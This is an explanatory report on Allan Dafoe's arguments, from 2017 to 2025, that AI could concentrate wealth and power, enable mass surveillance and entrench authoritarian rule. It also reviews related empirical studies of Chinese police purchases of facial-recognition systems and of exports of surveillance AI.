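# Allan Dafoe on AI, Concentrated Power, Surveillance and Authoritarian Rule

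## What Dafoe has said about AI and political power since 2017

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who studies how humanity can best manage the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as a group inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and left in 2021 for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Since 2017 he has argued that AI could concentrate wealth and power in fewer hands, make it cheap to watch an entire population, and help authoritarian rulers stay in power.

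The argument concerns what AI makes possible and is not a forecast. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, the slides for a 2017 conference talk, Dafoe wrote that people who draw attention to a technological risk need only think that attention might reduce it, even if they consider the risk improbable or the technology beneficial on balance. On a later slide he warned against being too sure that some development will happen, being too sure that it won't, and deciding that uncertainty makes the question not worth studying.

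By *AI governance*, Dafoe means the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, including customs among researchers, together with the effort to study and improve them. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for what was then a very young field, distinguished it from AI safety. Safety researchers work on the technical problem of how to build AI, while governance researchers work on the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it.

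The other term is *general purpose technology*. In *AI Governance*, his overview chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (Oxford University Press), Dafoe says such a technology must be a valuable input to many processes, economic and otherwise, and enable important complementary inventions. Printing, the steam engine, electricity and the computer all qualify, and he thinks AI may turn out to be the purest case. These technologies matter politically because they tend to enrich a society as a whole while shifting wealth and power among its members. They are also hard to control, as Dafoe explained in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), a podcast interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He contrasted AI with nuclear energy, which was useful but never crucial. Some stages of nuclear energy production make little sense for a country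 that is not considering a bomb, so inspectors know where to look, but an AI system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one.

### From the study of war to DeepMind

When Dafoe was an undergraduate, a graph by the futurist Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that very powerful computers would arrive within a hundred years, though he thought Kurzweil was far too optimistic about the social consequences. He began a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell University. His department explained technologies by the choices of the people who make them, but Dafoe was more interested in the long trends that nobody seems to choose. He wrote a master's thesis on technological determinism, roughly the view that technology shapes history in ways societies can only partly resist, and used nineteenth-century Japan as one of his cases. Then, as he told Wiblin and Harris, he was distracted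 by great-power politics. He moved to political science, wrote his doctorate on war and peace between great powers, and spent his early career at Yale, studying why war has declined and how reputation and honour drive war.

Dafoe kept talking about AI at parties, and often ended by telling people not to worry because machines were still worse than humans at the board game Go. That reassurance no longer held after DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo in 2016. Dafoe had planned to take up AI once he had tenure, but he now contacted the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute instead of waiting. By the time of the interview, almost a dozen people were working in the centre there. Someone with his training is likely to see rivalry between states behind many problems, and Dafoe usually does in his writing on AI.

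His reasons for joining DeepMind come from a second, much longer interview, which 80,000 Hours published in February 2025. He was already advising DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg informally, and he concluded that he could advise them and others better from inside the company. Behind this lay a view of history: at pivotal moments a lot depends on the ideas and character of the few people in the room. He also wanted to strengthen decision-makers whose character he trusted, and he counted Hassabis and Legg among them. This sits a little oddly beside a warning about power passing to elites and leaders. (He might reply that if power is going to gather in a few rooms anyway, somebody had better be in them who has thought about it.)

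At the time of that interview, Dafoe was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as Google's Gemini. His team tested such models for dangerous capabilities, advised on norms, policies and regulation, and tried to anticipate what more powerful systems would bring. He had also helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on making AI systems better at solving cooperation problems.

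### Third on one list, first on another

In the 2017 slides, the earliest of these texts, Dafoe listed six "extreme challenges" that AI could pose in the near term. He was apparently speaking to AI researchers, since one slide covers what they in particular could contribute. The first challenge was mass labour displacement and inequality. The second was AI oligopolies, meaning markets that a few firms come to dominate because newcomers cannot match their costs or their head start. The third, "Surveillance and Control", covered mass surveillance, intimate profiling, persuasion tailored to the individual, and repression by autonomous weapons. The last three were nuclear stability, military advantage and accidents.

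So authoritarian rule specifically comes third, but all of the top three involve concentrated power. This distinction matters for the rest of the report because Dafoe moves between the narrow topic and the broad one without clearly marking the shift.

The interview that Wiblin and Harris published on 18 May 2018 was recorded earlier, and in it Dafoe referred to "2017 AI" as the AI of the day. He had just given a talk at a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Robert Wiblin asked how he would answer people who think superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at every important task, is far off or not very risky. Dafoe set superintelligence aside and imagined that algorithms stopped improving and chips stopped getting faster, while people kept gathering data, building sensors and buying computers. Even then, he saw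 four extreme risks: unemployment and inequality, global oligopoly with a return to economic nationalism, surveillance and control, and a less stable nuclear balance.

Dafoe again put surveillance third and said he would go through it quickly. He did not think it would be very hard to build a complete system for monitoring the public, identifying people who might obstruct some political aim, and tailoring persuasion to them. When Wiblin remarked that all this needs is a major state willing to do it, Dafoe agreed, but added that where the public has power, the public would also have to fail to defend itself.

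In that conversation, Dafoe cited the danger of AI-assisted dictatorship as one reason for people who expected slow progress to pay attention to AI. Someone who already expected human-level AI soon did not need this reason.

The research agenda came out on 27 August 2018, but its first draft dates from July 2017, so the agenda, the slides and the interview all reflect roughly one year's thinking. In the introduction, Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk. The first is *robust totalitarianism*, by which he means total political control that AI tools make hard to overturn. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, ubiquitous sensors and people's digital traces could move power "away from publics, towards elites and especially leaders", and even democracies would become vulnerable. The other three are great-power war, AI systems that do not share human values, and the gradual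 loss of things people care about because rivals who give them up gain an advantage.

Totalitarianism's apparent rise from third place to first within months can be explained without a change of mind, and the text does not require one.

The abstract of the same agenda lists "reinforced totalitarianism" fourth, after labour displacement, inequality and oligopoly. This order is weak evidence of what worried Dafoe most. In the overview he introduces international security with the words "Potentially most importantly". He tells readers in the preface not to expect strong advice on what to prioritise, and in a footnote he thanks a colleague, Daniel Dewey, for suggesting the statement of the risks.

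In the body of the agenda, Dafoe gives surveillance one paragraph and repression and persuasion another, compared with several pages on international security. He offers three reasons why forms of government matter for extreme stakes, and two of them concern world politics: domestic change could alter the character of the American and Chinese governments, and it will affect which global institutions are feasible. He also notes that AI might equally help citizens to organise or hold officials to account. But he writes that questions about domestic politics are generally less relevant if AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as people across most tasks) arrives within ten years.

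### The Handbook chapter

In the *Oxford Handbook* chapter, Dafoe again opens with four kinds of risk, three of them recognisably those of 2018. The heading of the first has changed from "Robust totalitarianism" to "Inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism". The paragraph under it starts with workers' falling share of income and labour markets in which a few people take most of the rewards. It then discusses polarisation, manipulation, and the chance that such shocks unsettle the social order and bring radical alternatives to power. Totalitarianism first appears in the last sentence, with almost the same tools as before: surveillance, manipulation, lie detection and autonomous weapons.

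The danger no longer has its own heading, but the new paragraph still covers it. The paragraph also describes how a democracy might weaken before anyone takes control of it, whereas the older one went more or less straight to the instruments of control. According to a footnote, the section draws on Dafoe's 2020 essay about AI governance and its theory of impact, meaning how research in the field is supposed to make a difference. Some of the broader account therefore probably dates from the year before he joined DeepMind.

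Elsewhere in the chapter he is less certain about the direction of change than the word "totalitarianism" might suggest. It is too early, he writes, to say with confidence whether AI will strengthen the state, weaken it or transform it. A few pages later he commits himself further: where citizens and authorities live in an uneasy truce over surveillance, AI is likely to tip the balance towards the state. (The two statements are compatible, since the second covers a narrower case, but a reader who met only one of them would come away with the wrong impression.)

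The abstract does not mention authoritarian rule. Dafoe's strongest language there is about security competition between great powers, which he says can produce existential risks and is among the hardest things to govern. He also counts political centralisation among the dangers of solving this problem, because a global authority strong enough to end that competition could become totalitarian.

### The 2025 interview

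In the nearly three-hour conversation with Dafoe that 80,000 Hours published in February 2025, authoritarianism comes up only in passing. When Dafoe uses the word, he is reporting the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that nuclear power suits authoritarian politics better than wind or solar does. Most of the conversation is about technological determinism, cooperation between AI systems, the testing of models, and the policies of AI companies.

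Dafoe does touch on related themes. He says AI that could replace skilled workers at most tasks would have profound political and economic effects. He worries that AI systems that cooperate much better with one another than with people could leave humans behind as decision-makers. Wiblin raises the question of concentrated power in companies like Dafoe's employer, suggesting that they are building AGI without democratic consent. Dafoe answers that this is an important concern, but that a free press, nonprofits and government agencies already give the public some involvement.

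Three facts about the recording limit what can be inferred from the silence. Wiblin chose the topics. About an hour before the end, he also said that he had been talking to Dafoe in a personal capacity about earlier work and now wanted to talk to him as a DeepMind employee. All the questions about company policy and democratic legitimacy came after that. Finally, the conversation doesn't show what Dafoe has thought since autumn 2024. It seems to date from then because the two men already know about the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, and mention meetings still to come in November.

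### How far the emphasis has moved

Dafoe's daily work has changed. In 2018 he was mapping a research field that included topics as different as inequality and nuclear submarines, and by 2024 he was running a team that tests and plans for one company's models. But there is little evidence in the texts that he had come to think authoritarian rule was a smaller danger. He repeated the central claim in the *Handbook* nearly word for word, and he had already singled out international security in 2018. The largest apparent shift depends on comparing two documents he wrote himself with an interview that someone else led.

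Dafoe's new job is the obvious explanation for what shift there is, though the *Handbook* chapter complicates it. An employee of a large AI company has less freedom to speculate publicly about oligopoly, and a team that tests models will naturally talk about that work. Dafoe also agreed with Wiblin that dangers arising from the structure of society usually need a remedy from government, which would mean a company could not fix much of what this subject covers. But the chapter cites work from 2022, so Dafoe finished it after the move, and it still contains the warnings about surveillance, inequality and concentrated markets.

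Shorter timelines could have had the same effect, and Dafoe had already given the reasoning in his remark about AGI within ten years. But the published figures do not show timelines shortening in the earlier period. In the agenda, he reported that the median AI researcher gave human-level AI about a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and a 25% chance within twenty. In the *Handbook*, the figures are 8% and 22%, which if anything imply slightly longer timelines. These are survey answers, not his own forecasts, and he may well have revised his view afterwards, but in the 2025 interview he calls AGI probable without giving a date.

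Another possible explanation is division of labour. Dafoe urged researchers from the start to specialise according to their strengths, and the field has since grown enough for them to do so. Other people at Google DeepMind now write on some of the questions he once listed. For example, the DeepMind Institute, the company's collection of essays on AGI and society, includes one by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas on economic policy. That is weak evidence of how colleagues divide the work, and it doesn't directly concern surveillance or dictatorship. Dafoe's own hiring plans are slight evidence against this explanation. When 80,000 Hours asked whom his side of the company was looking for, he named experts in international politics and, immediately afterwards, experts in domestic politics.

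## How AI could shift power to rulers and owners

In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe names six things that seem especially important in determining how liberal and democratic a government is: the distribution of wealth and the technologies of surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. AI could change all six. He expects changes in wealth, surveillance, repression and persuasion to mostly favour people who already have capital or authority, while better advice and easier collective action could help citizens. He only sketched this in 2018. The *Handbook* chapter fills in much of the economics and political science, but he still asks readers to treat his propositions as hypotheses.

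### From cheap copies to concentrated ownership

The economic argument starts with costs. Dafoe's example is a mapping service, which takes a massive investment to build and then costs almost nothing to offer to one more user. AI is similar. He told Wiblin and Harris that training a system took "one to 100 million times" more computing power than running it. A firm with many customers can spread the cost of training over all of them, while a newcomer has to recover it from a few. (The ratio compares training with running a single copy. A firm with hundreds of millions of users runs a great many copies, so its total running costs can still be large.)

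A good product attracts users, whose data make the product better. Some services also become more useful as more people join, as telephone networks did. The result tends to be a natural oligopoly. In 2018 Dafoe pointed to Google in search, Facebook in social networking and Amazon in online shopping. He wrote that AI seems to be generating such firms "or is at least associated with" them. AI may not always be the cause, since a social network can dominate simply because everyone's friends are on it.

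Dafoe expected AI to displace middle-class jobs, with worse-paid work replacing them in the near term. He also expected it to keep shrinking the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Capital is much less evenly spread than wages, so a falling labour share raises inequality even if nothing else changes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the richest tenth of a population receive 30% of all labour income and 70% of all capital income. If labour income makes up 60% of total income, they receive 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70%, or 46%, of the total. If labour's share falls to 40%, they receive 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 70%, or 54%. They gain eight percentage points of national income even though their shares of labour and capital income stay the same. The other nine-tenths might still be better off. If AI doubled total income from 100 to 200 over the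 same period, their income would rise from 54 to 92. So Dafoe can consistently describe AI as a potential gain for everyone and as a threat to the relative equality that democracy depends on.

Dafoe also describes forces that work against concentration. Digital goods are cheap to copy and hard to keep from people, so a billionaire and a median earner mostly use the same films, books and navigation apps. He thinks free services are plausibly worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to someone with a smartphone. That is a good reason to expect living standards to diverge less than incomes, but it has little bearing on power, because a free navigation app doesn't help anyone finance a campaign or build a data centre.

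The spread of knowledge is a more serious obstacle to oligopoly. Sometimes a rival can catch up much faster just by learning that something is possible. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe cited estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, which imply that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. But he added that a two-year-old model is far inferior to the best ones. A few firms could therefore keep control of the most advanced models while models with older abilities spread to almost everybody.

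Most countries do not have a leading AI firm. Those without one fear losing the most rewarding part of the world economy, so they may protect and subsidise national champions, which ties big companies more closely to the state. Successful AI companies could also be hard to tax. If they can easily move, countries may compete to tax them least, which would leave less to redistribute. Dafoe leaves open whether AI businesses are rooted enough in one territory to prevent this. The answer matters because a government that can tax the owners can offset much of the shift in the illustration.

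### Ruling with fewer willing helpers

Rulers need to know what people are doing, and they need other people to carry out their orders. Dafoe argues that AI could make surveillance much cheaper and reduce rulers' reliance on others to carry out orders.

Dafoe argues that when a buyer deals with a seller, or an employer with an employee, the party that learns more about the other can usually get a better deal. The stakes are higher in politics, where a coup's success often depends on when the incumbent hears about it. The telegraph and radio reduced the independence of ambassadors and ships' captains because the capital could now follow events and send instructions.

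AI extends surveillance to whole populations. People leave records without meaning to, through searches, emails, phone signals and faces on camera. Software can turn hours of video of a public square into a list of who was there, when, and what they did, whereas secret police once had to pay people to watch. Dafoe concluded in 2018 that the immediate effect seems to be a shift of power to whoever can use such information, which would plausibly strengthen governments and thus authoritarian systems.

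Profiling and persuasion use the same records. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that much of the research money in advertising goes into working out how to make a person buy something or feel differently about it. A government could use those methods to identify a likely opponent and choose the message most likely to persuade them. This part of the argument is weaker than the part about surveillance, which doesn't require its subjects' agreement, because it assumes that tailored messages work well on people who may not want to hear them.

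Repression has historically required soldiers to agree to carry it out. Dafoe said many authoritarian governments fell because the army would not fire on citizens. Autonomous weapons could remove that check if orders no longer passed through people who might refuse them.

Another example with invented numbers shows why it matters how many people must obey. Suppose an order to shoot goes through ten commanders, all of whom must obey, and each obeys with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If a single operator controls the weapons and is just as likely to obey, the chance is 80%.

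This protection depends on officers deciding independently, but real officers watch one another, and one officer's refusal or obedience can lead others to do the same. The ruler can also choose the officers. If profiling allowed the ruler to replace commanders of doubtful loyalty until each obeyed with probability 0.98, all ten would obey about 82% of the time, slightly more often than the lone operator. Surveillance can therefore give a ruler much of the control that autonomous weapons would, even when the soldiers are human. Dafoe lists the two technologies separately, but a dictator would probably be able to secure loyal officers before acquiring autonomous weapons.

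In the *Handbook*, Dafoe adds a way AI could shift power even without a dictator. Police officers, managers and teachers used to make many decisions in their heads, where no authority could inspect them. As sensors record more behaviour and software makes more of the choices, whoever holds political control can examine those decisions and change the rules behind them. This may be welcome, for instance when it exposes bias. But it also gives political factions more to fight over, which Dafoe compares to the discovery of natural resources under a disputed border. He suggests that people may come to see the time before AI as one of significant individual autonomy.

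### What citizens could gain

The same technologies could help people hold the powerful to account. Busy citizens might use a personal AI adviser to read legislation, compare candidates and work out where their interests lie, without spending much time on it. Translation could let people organise across languages. Filters could steer readers away from unreliable news, though Dafoe notes that they could also confine readers more thoroughly to their own side's news. Citizens could also use surveillance to monitor officials, who in a sense work for them but whose conduct they often can't see.

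Dafoe's best example concerns voting. Under American rules, a voter who prefers a third party usually wastes their vote by supporting it alone. He imagines a citizen who could promise to back the third-party candidate if 40% of the rest of the electorate agreed to do the same. An AI system could collect such promises, detect when enough of them were compatible, and tell everyone that it was safe to switch. This would let people who already shared a preference act on it together, without anyone having to change their mind.

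There are two difficulties with relying on these forces. The first is that Dafoe thinks a really useful political adviser might require something close to AGI and so arrive late, whereas he thought the AI of 2017 was enough to build a system for monitoring the public. The second is that a tool for finding scattered supporters of a neglected cause can also find dissidents. He suggests scraping social media to assemble new coalitions, but a secret police force could scrape the same pages. The effect depends on who runs the system and what happens to the people it identifies, so these tools help citizens most where they are already fairly safe.

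Still, Dafoe cites the printing press and modern encryption as inventions that weakened central control. He also recalls that the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade Americans that Sputnik, the Soviet satellite, was not very significant. The public disagreed, and within months the government had reoriented its technology policy. The public can overrule its leaders, though in this case it pushed a reluctant government further into a race.

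### Competition and its costs

Dafoe argues that competition can lead a society to accept surveillance or oligopoly even if it dislikes them. His argument comes from his early work on technological determinism. Historians of technology have a saying that technology opens a door but does not force anyone to walk through it. Dafoe agreed that technology opens the door, but told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage by adopting a technology, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

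Dafoe pictures selection working in layers. People are free to follow their own ideas on a small scale, but a way of life can last and spread only if it supports itself economically, survives its armed neighbours and avoids destroying its environment. Societies usually adapt without being conquered, because they anticipate what competition would do to them and adjust in advance, just as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes.

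Dafoe, drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes, gives British electricity as an example. In his account, local power stations suited a British preference for local democracy and survived until around the Second World War, when the cost became excessive and the country moved towards a national grid. But in 1926 Parliament had already created the board that built the grid, so there was economic pressure well before the war. Dafoe's main example is the opening of Japan in the 1850s.

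Wiblin objected that Britain hardly designs its cities or housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a lot, but said that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics. He also acknowledged the deeper problem that if societies respond to competition mainly by anticipating it, a critic can just as well say they are driven by an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. The thesis is most convincing where the outside pressure is visible and the society plainly did not want to change.

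The idea of *structural risk* follows from this view. Dafoe and his colleague Remco Zwetsloot introduced it in 2019 because people were sorting the dangers of technology into misuse, where somebody does harm on purpose or through negligence, and accidents, where the technology fails. A structural risk arises from the situation in which people use a technology, and need not involve a fault or a criminal. The danger in the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, came from a rivalry that made brinkmanship look reasonable to both sides, even though the leaders were legitimate and the missiles were not faulty.

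This is also why Dafoe thinks tests of a single model will miss such risks, even though his own team runs these tests. He compares AI to railways. According to a number of historians, railways gave an advantage to whichever country mobilised its army first, and made mobilisation very hard to stop once it had begun. An inspector could have examined every rail and locomotive without discovering this. Google DeepMind tests persuasion by having volunteers talk to a model and seeing, for example, whether it can get them to click on a link. This is useful and could reveal an ability that feeds into a structural risk, but it cannot show whether a ministry will deploy a million copies of the model, or whether its rivals will feel obliged to do the same.

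In *value erosion from competition*, the last of Dafoe's four catastrophic risks, rivals gradually sacrifice privacy, equality or safety to stay ahead. The 2018 agenda includes accountability and democracy among the things that participants in an AI race would be tempted to trade away. Companies can also defend concentrated ownership as being in the national interest. Dafoe cites the claim, in notes that Mark Zuckerberg brought to Congress, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

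Dafoe estimates how much rivals would give up to win using a model of a contest in which two players keep raising the loss or risk they will accept until one concedes, and both bear what they have bid. Rational players who understand the game each give up, on average, about a third of what the prize is worth to them. Dafoe applies this to nuclear war, arguing that leaders who thought winning a technology race mattered as much as avoiding such a war might accept something like a 33% risk of one. Nothing in the model implies that they would be more careful with civil liberties, which they may value less. Since the third is an average, losses in some contests would be larger, and Dafoe adds that proud or overconfident leaders could do much worse than the model predicts.

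The common objection to value erosion is that people have become richer and freer through centuries of competition. Dafoe replies that earlier upheavals, such as the adoption of farming, did not obviously improve human lives. The gains since the industrial revolution may have come about because machines made workers more productive, educated and free workers were the most productive, and strong states therefore needed their citizens' support. AI could end this if it replaces workers more than it assists them, and if governments no longer need people's cooperation.

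This is the most important step in the argument because it joins the economic route to the political one. But it holds only if control helps states compete, which Dafoe has not shown. A state whose engineers are afraid to report bad news may build worse weapons and worse AI. As long as success depends on skilled people who speak candidly, the competitive pressure he describes could protect open societies.

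### Permanent tyranny, weak states and empty elections

The most direct objection to concerns about robust totalitarianism is that it is unlikely. In 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considered a regime that lasts for millennia or forever, and concluded that this would take several unlikely steps: a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself indefinitely. Past regimes fell to foreign enemies, resistance at home, or the trouble that followed a leader's death or departure. A very rough calculation in the article put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%.

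In that calculation, 80,000 Hours estimated that a dictator who had the technical means and tried to use them would have a 5% chance of success. It chose a low figure partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so the estimate can't be a reason not to resist. Other people's guesses differ widely. The economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. David Althaus, replying to the profile online, gave its estimate for permanent control of the world as about one in 30,000. He thought it considerably more likely that a totalitarian regime would control some non-trivial fraction of humanity's future.

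Much of this disagreement is about which regimes count. The objection is strong against the prospect of a permanent world dictatorship, but Dafoe's phrase requires only that a regime be hard to overturn. A dictatorship that used AI to hold one large country for sixty years would fall far short of stable totalitarianism, but it would still be what he warned about. 80,000 Hours itself says that entrenchment in a single great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

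It also accepts most of his mechanisms, names nearly the same tools, and strengthens his argument by describing how a regime might outlast its ruler. Dafoe explains how a ruler might survive a rebellion but doesn't address this. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could direct an AI system to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death, with error correction to prevent those goals from drifting.

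Another challenge to Dafoe's argument is that the state might lose power. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier argue that a free society needs a state strong enough to govern and a public strong enough to restrain it. AGI could upset this balance by producing a despotic state, or by empowering private groups until the state can no longer govern effectively. Dafoe reasons that better information would strengthen governments, but companies may be the ones holding that information. His own economic argument also describes firms that could outgrow the governments meant to tax them. Rulers and owners might become allies or rivals, and he does not say what would decide which.

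Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours how owners could gain power without anyone overthrowing a government. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies, so the candidates approve of what those companies do. Hardly anyone has a job. Voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, and they are getting richer and do not much mind the arrangement. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

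Hadshar adds to Dafoe's account that people may fail to resist because they cannot tell what is happening, either because events move too fast or because powerful people are deliberately confusing them. Dafoe also worries about manipulation, but for Hadshar, confusion disables the checks that should stop the other threats.

She also extends his point about soldiers to every kind of work. Launching a coup, invading a country and running Amazon all require many people to cooperate, and their reluctance limits what a leader can attempt. Money can buy only so much human help, because people have particular skills and scruples, large organisations become inefficient, and new workers take decades to grow up. Owners can copy AI workers as fast as they can buy computing power. The rich could then turn wealth into power, and power back into wealth, much faster than today.

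The world is still far from that point. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, her 2025 profile for 80,000 Hours, that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. But 80,000 Hours now counts the problem "among the most pressing issues in the world", a much stronger judgement than the one it made about stable totalitarianism. Extreme power concentration is also a broader danger, since it need not be permanent or involve a dictator.

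Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range history has already seen, but in 2018 Dafoe thought existing AI was already enough for extreme risks. They are thinking of different mechanisms. Fairly narrow systems are enough to watch a population and replace reluctant soldiers if a government wants to use them that way, so that danger is nearest in countries that are already authoritarian. Making most citizens economically unnecessary requires machines that can do most of their work, and would threaten democracies as well.

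## What history, experiments and systems in use show

### Japan before and after 1853

To test his thesis that competition pushes unwilling societies into new technology, Dafoe looked for a community that had deliberately resisted competitive pressure. He wanted such a case because long trends, such as the steady growth of computing power, do not show what drives them. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed for about 250 years. Japan had firearms when the period began, he told 80,000 Hours, but the shogunate gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the skill.

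In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags so they could ask him to stop a bombardment. He promised to return in a year with more ships. Some fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, a change of regime in the emperor's name. The new government sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry.

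Dafoe considers Japan a clear case because its motive is easy to see. Japan had wanted little to do with the West for two centuries, then reversed course after seeing what Western ships could do. Elsewhere, countries often copy richer neighbours they admire, which makes it hard to tell whether they are acting from admiration or fear of defeat.

Wiblin pointed out that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island. A state on the Asian steppe would have felt the threat of invasion much sooner, so we can't infer from Japan how long other countries might resist. Dafoe also chose the case because it illustrated his thesis. A fair test would include countries that also faced Western gunboats but responded differently, such as Qing China, which lost two wars to European powers between 1839 and 1860 and modernised far more slowly. Japan also never fully gave up guns. Its lords kept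 matchlocks, and villagers used them to scare off wild boar.

More importantly, the Japanese case offers no evidence that rivalry favours surveillance or dictatorship, though it does support the claim that rivals can force a technology on a country. Perry's cannon gave Japan a reason to acquire cannon, but did not determine how the country would be governed. The Meiji reformers abolished samurai privileges and opened a partly elected parliament in 1890, while a small group of leaders kept most of the power.

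### What Chinese police bought after protests

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps China's government keep control by comparing places that have more of the technology with similar places that have less. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between public security agencies, such as local police, and facial-recognition firms.

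When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Places with many protests may differ in other ways, so the economists also made an estimate using only the unrest they could predict from the weather, because thunder or rain affects whether a crowd gathers. That estimate was higher, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

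It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police who expect trouble buy more equipment, so a simple comparison could make the equipment look useless. The economists therefore asked how much protest-friendly weather raised unrest in places with different amounts of AI. Their main estimate amounts to this:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *S*

Here *S* is the stock of police AI, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock and 0.69, a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation larger. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, although cameras without AI had no clear effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which counts against the possibility that well-run places simply have more software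 and fewer protests.

Two further results match mechanisms Dafoe described. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. The state needed fewer people on patrol but still needed people to read the output. Within two years of its first contract from an area with recent unrest, a supplier had also produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including products for commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. Repression can therefore fund innovation, which weakens the hope that autocracies will fall behind technically.

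The central estimate is somewhat imprecise. It misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis and passes it once the economists control for population. Police also chose where to put the AI, so hidden differences between prefectures could still affect the result. And a drop in local protests doesn't show that nobody can overturn the regime. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's stability.

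### Selling surveillance abroad

A companion study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), counted 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China's surveillance exports tilted towards autocracies and weak democracies by about 22 percentage points. American exports showed no such tilt.

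In raw numbers, mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than other countries, with an average of 18 deals each against 8.5, because they are generally richer. The other countries were ahead only in purchases from China, with an average of 2.2 deals each against 1.6.

In years of unrest, autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance equipment from China, and the quality of their elections declined. Purchases had not been rising beforehand, so the unrest probably caused the increase. But the cameras may not have damaged the elections, because a government that had already decided to crack down might both buy cameras and harass the opposition. The data come from company announcements and news reports, include a price for only about 5% of deals, and do not show how buyers used the equipment.

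Spending has continued. In March 2026 the African Digital Rights Network and the Institute of Development Studies reported that at least 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion in total on AI-enabled city surveillance, according to African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*. Nigeria spent $470 million, about $2 per person, while Mauritius spent $456 million, about $350 for each of its roughly 1.3 million people.

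Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, think AI may matter most for such buyers. China took decades to build its control apparatus, in which neighbourhood committees and local police stations support the software, and a government that could never have built one can now buy key components off the shelf. This is plausible, but if China's cameras work because of the committees, a government that imports only the cameras may get much less for its money.

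### When AI fails a ruler

China has one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, yet Carrozza and colleagues point out that recorded protests there have kept rising. This is consistent with the study of police purchases, which compared places with more and less AI. Unrest can rise everywhere, as it could if the economy worsened, while rising less where the police are better equipped. But the rising total is evidence that surveillance has not made protest impossible.

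One reason may be bad data. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, argues that frightened people stop saying what they think, so a censorship system has few examples of dissent to learn from. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a real company's model for scoring how politically sensitive a post is. The model's accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises. Training on more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped significantly, so censors can benefit from free discussion abroad.

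The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, is less impressed by that remedy, because people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms. Human censors still judge the ambiguous cases. A separate study from the one on police purchases, also titled *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025), examined a commercial Chinese censorship system. The system's decisions differed notably from those of human censors, but it was good at sorting information and profiling users on a large scale. Such a system may still help officials decide whom to watch, even if it misjudges individual posts.

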